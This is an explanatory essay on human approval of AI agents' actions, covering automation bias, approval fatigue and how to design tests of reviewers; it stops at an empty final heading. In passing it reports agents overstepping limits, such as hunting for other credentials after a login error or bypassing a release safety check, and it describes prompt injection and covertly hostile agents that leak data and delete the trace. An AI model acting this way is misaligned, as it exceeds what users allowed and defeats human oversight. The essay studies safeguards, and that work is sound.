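# Testing whether people approve harmful actions proposed by AI

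## How human approval of AI actions works

Human approval is a safeguard in which an AI system proposes an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. Companies build it into coding assistants, web-browsing agents and software that advises on decisions, and European law includes a version of it. It protects people only if the person deciding refuses harmful proposals. Researchers test this by showing people harmful proposals, usually among many ordinary ones, and counting how many of the harmful ones they approve.

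A low-autonomy AI system proposes actions but needs a person's approval before they take effect. The person who approves or refuses them, called the reviewer, can be the user who typed the request, a programmer, or someone whose job is to check the AI's proposals.

An AI agent's level of autonomy is often a setting. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a paper on a platform where AI agents run scientific computations, describes three such settings. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and suggests changes, which the user makes by hand. At "approve", the default, the agent works freely inside the user's project but has to ask before it changes anything elsewhere or submits a computing job. At "autopilot", it never asks for permission. The agent can look things up without permission at every level.

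### One command, from proposal to effect

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of incidents with its agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. Branches can be stored on the programmer's machine or on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

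When human approval is switched on, the program around the model holds the model's command and checks it against a set of rules. Reading a file usually passes, and deleting something usually does not. This command would delete branches, so the program displays an approval prompt, which shows the reviewer one proposed action and asks them to allow or refuse it. If the reviewer allows it, the program runs the command, which deletes the branches from the server. If the reviewer refuses, the branches stay, and the agent has to find another way or ask what the user meant.

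The reviewer sees only a small part of this. The prompt shows a line of code, but not whether a colleague still needs the branches. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving the commands of coding agents, points out that scripts and programs in a project may do more than their names suggest, so a reviewer could read every word of a command and still not know what it will do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, the person is only being notified and has no control.

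As of March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, the company began moving new sessions to an automated check, in which a model, rather than a person, allows or blocks each proposed action. The agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

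Other products rely more on the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four asked the user to decide at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. They object that commercial agents often make users choose between repeated prompts and an automated reviewer that users can neither inspect nor control.

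### What people approve

A reviewer may have to judge more than a single command. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that asks for approval at several points in one task. In one example, an employee wants a shuttle to work the next day. Before acting, the agent shows a plan, and the employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot. Later the agent stops so that the employee can enter payment details and approve the booking. When the task is done, the employee traces the agent's steps to check that it booked the right shuttle.

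Approving a plan takes little effort and happens early, when a misunderstanding is easy to fix. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step. For example, a plan to delete old branches may be sound, but the pattern used to select them could match the wrong ones. People do seem to engage more with plans than with single requests. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with safety, since users can reject a harmless plan because they would rather do the job another way.

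Approving a single action has the reverse weakness. The reviewer sees the exact command but has to remember, or reconstruct, what it is for.

An AI system may instead recommend a judgment, for example that two photographs show the same person. The reviewer approves the recommendation by acting on it, and there may be no prompt or button.

Finally, people approve finished work, such as a code change that a programmer reads before it joins the shared code. This kind of review may well become more common as automated checks replace approval prompts. Anthropic cites customers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro whose agents run without stopping and hand engineers completed changes to review, in Nuro's case by the next morning. But reviewers can miss silent defects, which are faults in code that passes the visible automatic tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming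 tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a silent defect. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misread that evidence when they had it. Reviewing finished work also comes too late to stop anything the agent did along the way. Rejecting a change keeps bad code out of the product but does not restore a file that the agent deleted while writing it.

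### Where harmful proposals come from

A harmful proposal is a proposed action, recommendation or piece of code that the reviewer should refuse because it would do damage or break the user's instructions. The definition does not require intent because most known cases involve none.

Many harmful actions are plain errors. The agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own. Anthropic describes a case in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A related problem is overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the user asked for. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Another saw a safety check fail before a software release and tried again with an option that skips the check. Overreach is hard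 for a reviewer to judge because it looks like competent problem-solving, and up to a point it is. It is harmful because it crosses a limit that the user has in mind but the command on the screen doesn't show.

An agent can also propose something harmful because of text it has read. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The reviewer may then be asked, in the middle of their own task, to approve a command that serves the attacker. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. Most of those that state what they defend against treat the agent as the adversary because it may be hijacked or mistaken, without assuming that it is malicious.

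The remaining possibility is a model that favours an outcome of its own and steers towards it. Anthropic tests each model for this but wrote that it did not see it in practice, so there is much less evidence for it than for overreach. Such a model would still change the reviewer's position, because reviewers rely on what the agent tells them. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the input to its automated check, so that the agent cannot use a plausible excuse to talk the checker into a bad decision. A human reviewer normally reads those messages and may have little else to go on.

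### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error means acting on wrong advice, for example when a programmer approves a delete command because the agent proposed it. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, for example when a programmer overlooks a password in a finished code change because the agent's summary didn't mention it.

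Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as they answer more approval prompts. It can lead to the same approvals as automation bias, but a tired reviewer may not particularly trust the agent and may just want to dismiss the prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This suggests fatigue but does not prove it, since most of those commands were probably safe.

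Reviewers can also fail by refusing good proposals. Mozannar and colleagues note that teams of people and AI systems often do worse than either would alone, partly because people rely on the AI too little or too much. Every needless refusal wastes time, and users who have to help the agent recover after their own refusals have little reason to keep using it.

Much of this worry predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses people who supervise chemical plants and similar automated processes. It argues that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may have become an inexperienced one, and will have to take over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. The operator also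 needs a feel for what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching an automated system was no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Plants tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a written log, but she remarked that this failed because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her deepest objection was that the operator's task is impossible. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then the operator cannot check those decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

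Unlike a dial on a wall, an approval prompt interrupts the reviewer and waits for an answer. But it could still fail the way the logbook did. The logbook also required a response, and operators gave one without paying the attention it was meant to ensure. Bainbridge also thought that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the most operator training. The same could be true of agents, because reviewers get less practice at spotting harmful proposals as those proposals become rarer.

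She did not think operators always trust machines too much. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also described a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents. People who use an agent have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. They must judge each request as an expert would while keeping track of a long chain of earlier steps. The more work they hand over, the less they practise the skills they need to judge those requests. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on fading skills comes from AI use in general, with less from people approving agents' actions. Its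 evidence on shortcuts is more directly relevant. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

### Why it matters in practice

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, which the law calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

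None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as those in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Even once it applies, Article 14 does not specify what share of bad outputs an overseer has to stop, and being aware of a bias does not ensure that an overseer will resist it.

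In responses to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, Anthropic and Perplexity both identified a core vulnerability called approval fatigue, in which users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving actions without looking. Microsoft argued in the same consultation for asking people to review only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the failings of confirmation prompts because it sells an alternative, but it is also admitting a flaw in a safeguard that its own product used by default.

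Knowing that a product has an approval prompt therefore tells us very little about how well people stop harmful actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for measuring what people detect, how well they intervene, and how much time and mental effort it takes them. This has been studied less than one might expect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field divided between controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks and papers that argue largely from concepts. A fair measurement also has to count the good work that gets through, because a reviewer who refuses everything stops every harmful proposal but makes the agent useless. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares human approval with automated review and with rules that users write in advance, recording both how much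 overreach each one blocks and how many of the necessary actions it lets the agent complete. A test of reviewers should likewise measure how many of the harmful proposals that reach them take effect and how many good ones they refuse.

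## Automation bias: how often people follow wrong advice

Psychologists studied how people respond to wrong advice from machines long before anyone approved an AI agent's commands. In most of their experiments, a computer recommends an answer and a person decides whether to use it. Like someone reviewing an agent's command, the person has to notice when the machine is wrong, but they can usually work out an answer themselves, which a reviewer often can't do.

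### Separating the bias from ordinary mistakes

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system might have made the same mistake alone, so counting the wrong diagnoses that doctors accept does not show how much the advice contributed. Researchers can measure this by comparing decisions on the same cases with wrong advice, correct advice and no advice.

Many experiments leave out the condition with no advice, which makes the effect of wrong advice look bigger. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points. An experiment that compares only wrong advice with correct advice will find a gap of 25 points, but 15 of those points come from the benefit of correct advice.

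Another method is to have people answer alone, then answer again after seeing the computer's advice. Researchers call it a negative consultation when someone drops a correct answer for a wrong one that the computer recommended, and a positive consultation when correct advice leads them to fix a mistake. In their review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) proposed measuring the bias by the rate of negative consultations. In a negative consultation, the first answer shows that the person could get the case right without help.

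Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this method with 28 pathology specialists, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with predictions from a working AI model. About half of its predictions were very accurate and the rest contained substantial errors. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, the minimum that a common DNA test needs, as the true percentage.

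The specialists made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 38 of them, or 7%, a specialist who had been right without the AI followed its advice and got the answer wrong. In 29, the advice led a specialist to correct a mistake.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the specialist was wrong from the start, neither of which could produce a negative consultation. The rate must have been higher among cases where the specialist was initially right and the AI was wrong. However, the specialists never judged the images twice without AI. Estimates by eye vary from day to day, so some of the 38 negative consultations would probably have crossed the 25% line without AI advice.

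The AI also made the specialists more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 when they used the AI. A tool can make most estimates slightly more accurate and still move some of them across a threshold that matters for the patient.

Estimates on a scale allow a finer measure, called the weight of advice. It divides the distance a person moved towards the advice by the distance between their first answer and the advice:

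weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51 on a variant of this measure. The variant counts movement in any direction, so ordinary variation between two guesses also counts as reliance. A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. More worryingly, the pathologists also moved towards wrong predictions, although not as far.

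### Flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, and half of them had an aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments outperformed those who also had the aid.

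*Automation*, a summary of Skitka's research for NASA, attributes a difference like this to having the aid. Both groups faced the same events, so the researchers could rule out general carelessness as the cause of the omission errors. On the events that the aid handled correctly, people with it did modestly better than people without it.

So an aid can be worth having even if it makes people worse at noticing its failures, as long as it rarely fails. That is a reasonable trade for a pilot who wants fewer errors overall, but it is much less reassuring when the person is a safeguard whose only job is to catch those failures.

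In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to make omission errors and commission errors. This finding may not apply to the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches, because the crews worked together and the Act requires separate checks. In the same experiment, training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

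Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, in which a person does not watch an automated system closely enough. They proposed a single model of the two problems, which researchers had mostly treated separately, and built it around attention. Complacency arises when people have several tasks and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. On this view, someone who doesn't believe a machine is always right can still fail to check it because they are attending to something else.

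That fits a programmer who answers approval prompts while thinking about another problem, but it does not cover every case. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found automation bias in people with only one task, possibly because the computer's answers were hard to check. The specialists in their own study also had only one task, which was to look at the images.

### Doctors with wrong advice

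Goddard and colleagues pooled results from medical studies and estimated that wrong advice from a computer raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. (Rosbach and colleagues cite the figure from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera.) The increase is relative, so if doctors working alone got 20% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. Goddard and colleagues also found that doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after getting advice at rates of 6% to 11%, so the pathologists' 7% is fairly typical.

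Other studies found far larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

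Different counting methods explain some of the gap between these results and the pathologists' 7%. The radiologists' low scores cover only cases where the suggestion was wrong, whereas the 7% covers every case. The drop in the radiologists' accuracy is also measured from cases with correct suggestions to cases with wrong ones, so it includes the loss of the help that correct suggestions gave. But these differences can't explain all of the gap. If very experienced radiologists would normally rate close to 80% of these mammograms correctly, wrong suggestions made them much less accurate. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which gave an attentive radiologist plenty of chances to become suspicious.

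*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times more likely. The tenfold figure is presumably an odds ratio, since accuracy cannot rise tenfold from a baseline above 10%.

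Most of these systems gave a short answer, such as a rating, whereas a language model can give a diagnosis with fluent reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice by researchers in Pakistan. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with their usual resources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

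The doctors did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Doctors given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given flawed recommendations also chose the right diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases instead of 90.5%.

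Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average effect. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether doctors with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters less because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

People also don't seem to know when they are following bad advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested it and 40.0% of the time when the system was wrong. Their confidence did not track whether the system was right.

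All of these are experiments, and doctors might be more careful with real patients, but there is some evidence that they follow wrong advice in practice too. *Black Box Warning* (2023), a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study of heart traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs.

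### People who reject correct advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both errors, comparing 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 people from nine countries who had been to university and were 25 or younger. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

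In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. These figures have the same weakness as the pathologists' 7%, because they appear to include rounds where the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

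By the paper's count, rejecting correct advice was much more common than accepting wrong advice, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The paper concludes that people in both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but I doubt that the numbers support this.

However, many of these people may have had nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals suggest that they also included advice that agreed with it. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. They analysed 516, nearly all of them. The advice would have been correct in about half of these, and they counted 229 cases in which a cadet rejected correct advice, or close to nine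 in ten. Yet the cadets had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, so in most of the 229 cases the cadet had probably already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better supported, although its cause is unclear. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for scores in practice rounds. This adjustment matters because the public got only 52% right in those rounds, hardly better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers suggest that military and AI training may explain the gap, but they did not test this, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets seemed to use the advice more selectively.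 They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public treated tested and untested advisers alike.

The evidence of reluctance is better for the pathologists. They followed the AI across the 25% line in only 67 of 560 estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues thought the pathologists were generally reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their own view, whether or not the AI was right.

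### What raises or lowers the effect

**Effort of checking.** In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as extracted by an AI system. Some of the figures were deliberately wrong. Half of the participants could reject a figure with one click, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

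Participants who had to enter a correction accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject anything. This didn't lower accuracy in this task, where both errors counted equally. The same reluctance would be a problem for someone who approves an agent's actions, because letting a harmful action through usually does more damage than refusing a good one.

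How hard an error was to see mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those that came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Automation bias may not explain all of the other 69%, because people who don't understand the rules will reject some correct figures as well as accept some wrong ones. On one table, the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason, and only 21% of participants recognised that it was. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they could not tell whether participants missed errors because they deferred to the AI or because they didn't know the rules.

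**Workload and time pressure.** Parasuraman and Manzey argued that competing tasks take attention away from checking. The evidence that time pressure does the same is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 in each condition. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but with only 19 cases in each condition, this difference could easily be chance. The pathologists did rely on the AI somewhat more under time pressure. In other research cited in the paper, some people relied on automation more under time pressure and others less.

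**Accountability and rewards.** *Check the box!* (2023), a paper on AI in hiring, reports that people in flight simulations showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when researchers tried to hold professional pilots accountable in a simulator, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it had no meaningful effect. However, the bonus was small, and trying harder doesn't help people who don't understand the rules.

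**Expertise.** Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Familiarity with a technology may have the opposite effect. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, citing Goddard and colleagues, notes that it can desensitise clinicians, so that they doubt their own instincts and accept wrong information.

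Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, offer a different explanation for the conflicting results. They suggest that much of the bias in earlier research came from participants with no incentive to check the advice. Among the studies they collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks like their own work. Of those that found it, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, two tested experts on tasks unlike their jobs, and three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. These add up to ten, not nine, so the tally contains an error.

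This is a serious challenge to experiments with online workers, but I don't think it fully explains the bias. Radiologists rate mammograms for a living, and wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced of them. The survey also compares studies that differ in several ways. Experts doing familiar work are likely to be more motivated than online workers, but they also know more, and the survey cannot show whether motivation or knowledge makes them less prone to the bias.

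People who distrust AI may check it better. Beck and colleagues measured 1,230 participants' attitudes to AI a week beforehand. Those with a lower opinion of AI missed fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not try to change anyone's attitude, so this is only a correlation.

Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. In the greenhouse gas experiment, however, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference. Three tables is a very short record, and participants who accepted the early mistakes may not have known about them. A programmer who has approved an agent's commands for months has seen far more evidence that the agent is usually right.

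## Designing a test of reviewers

When researchers plant harmful proposals among ordinary ones, the result depends heavily on the set-up. Someone who knows their job is to review, and sees six harmful proposals in twelve, is in a very different position from a programmer who sees one after an hour of routine commands.

Five recent experiments with AI agents show different ways to design such a test. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers did coding work, and one approval prompt in each session showed a dangerous command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or refuse single actions shown on one of four screens. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had people supervise an agent through a simulated day. *Looks Fine to Me* tested programmers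 on silent defects. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had people do tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly turned against them.

| Study | Participants | Proposals per person | Share harmful | What participants knew | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | The prompts of one coding session | One prompt | That it was an evaluation, but not of what | An automated check on the same commands |
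| Hossain and colleagues | 80 unpaid volunteers | 12 actions | 6 of 12 | That they had to approve or refuse an agent's actions | Four approval screens |
| Yan | 113 people from outside the software industry | 18 actions | 7 of 18 | That the study concerned working with an AI assistant | Approving every action, review by a model, rules set in advance |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 Python programmers | 6 pieces of code | 4 of 6, two of them silent | That the automatic checks covered only basic functions | Correct, silently faulty and visibly faulty code |
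| Li and colleagues | 303 online participants | 3 tasks | 3 of 3 | How to use the platform, with an emphasis on the task | Three kinds of warning |

### The proposal and the planted harm

An evaluator first has to decide what to ask people to approve. Single actions are the easiest to score, because each one gets a clear yes or no. Reviewing finished work is closer to how many programmers now use agents, but it takes much longer, so a study gets fewer judgments from each person.

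Li and colleagues gave participants whole tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate with an agent's help, and afterwards asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. This doesn't measure approval, because a person can notice an odd ranking and accept it anyway, or reject a bad cover letter without suspecting an attack.

The evaluator must also make sure that a reviewer can recognise the harm. Hossain and colleagues distinguish violations visible in the proposed action from those a reviewer can recognise only by knowing what happened earlier. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. A reviewer who sees only this request cannot know that, and could stop the leak only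 by refusing harmless requests too.

Hossain and colleagues included a screen like that on purpose, to find out how much extra information helped. If a study had no other screen, we could learn little about the reviewers from a high unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful proposals that people approve. Some of Li and colleagues' tasks have this weakness. In one, an email agent leaked private information and then deleted the message, so participants had very little to notice.

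Researchers also need grounds for calling a proposal harmful. Hossain and colleagues gave participants an explicit rule for judging, although only two of their four screens repeated it. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's assigned goals did not require it. This definition is close to how overreach happens in practice, but people may welcome help they did not ask for. When participants had to approve each action separately, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many probably saw nothing wrong with it. Yan acknowledges that what a task authorises can conflict with what a person wants.

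Some harms are harder to dispute. A silent defect, for example, breaks a requirement that the programmer has been able to read. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so no reasonable preference could justify choosing the worse one. But few of the decisions people make about agents are this clear-cut.

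Researchers must also decide how obvious to make the harm. If nearly every reviewer catches it, or nearly every reviewer misses it, they won't learn which screen or which reviewers are better. Obvious harm is still useful for finding out whether people read the prompts at all. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, so a reasonable difference of opinion is unlikely to explain its testers' approvals.

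*Looks Fine to Me* combined visible and silent faults, and a comment pointed out each visible one. A participant who fixes the visible faults but misses the silent ones is evidently doing the work but not looking beyond the checks. A single item's difficulty can also distort the result. The share of participants who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a study with only one of those tasks could have concluded that most people fix such defects or that very few do.

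Finally, the agent can be live or scripted. Li and colleagues used live language models, which made the conversations realistic but meant that the planted harm might not appear. When they tested this beforehand with GPT-4o, the harm appeared 98.9% of the time. Yan scripted all 18 actions, so everyone saw the same descriptions.

### How often harm appears

The base rate is the share of all proposals that are harmful. In the experiments in the table, it ranges from one prompt in a session to every task. Nobody knows the rate for agents in real use, but Anthropic thinks most of the commands its users see are safe.

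The best evidence that the base rate matters comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Laboratory studies usually put a target in half or all of the images. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues made targets rare and found that people became much more likely to miss them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists had raised this concern before that experiment. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also more likely to miss targets when they are rare.

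*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer, with no other change, raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. People might miss more because they become worse at telling targets from other objects, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity, or because they demand more evidence before they report a target, called a shift in the criterion.

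Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. These compared a condition where targets appeared in about half of the images with one where they usually appeared in 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "absent" (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity hardly changed, with a difference of 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37).

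Suppose a reviewer sees a stream of proposals, half of them harmful, and refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. If harmful proposals become rare, the same person might refuse only 70% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. On the standard model of such decisions, the reviewer is almost equally good at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones in both cases. So a test with many harmful proposals could overstate how often reviewers will refuse both kinds in their actual work.

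The shift may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications did not report enough data.

It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to approval prompts. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, but reviewers seldom find out immediately that an approval was a mistake. In some experiments where people sort things into categories without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and they start to put more things into the rare category. Judging whether a command is harmful resembles sorting at least as much as searching. But a reviewer who approves a command and sees the work continue normally does get a kind of feedback.

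Reviewers may also be especially likely to miss very rare targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the underlying paper, found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. A particular kind of harm can be very rare even when harm in general is not. About one mammogram in a hundred or two hundred shows cancer, but any one sign of it may be ten times rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who refuses dangerous deletions quite often might still have seen hardly any leaks of private data.

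Researchers still have a good reason to plant many harmful proposals, because rare events produce little data. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study made 960 decisions, 480 of them about harmful proposals. At a base rate of 1%, only about ten would have been about harmful proposals, far too few to compare four screens. Hossain and colleagues recognise that their even split is unrealistic and recommend that future studies vary it.

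Anthropic kept harm rare by planting one command per person and hiring over a thousand people. This design gives a good estimate of the group's miss rate but not of any individual's. If half of the group misses the command, the same half might miss it every time, or everyone might miss such commands half of the time, and each case would need a different remedy.

If a test includes several harmful proposals, the first may alert people to the rest. Yan used two orders of actions and spread the overreaching ones through the day. Hossain and colleagues recorded the order of the proposals and accounted for it in their analysis. Neither method makes people as unsuspecting as someone who has not seen a harmful proposal for weeks.

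### Planted threats at airports

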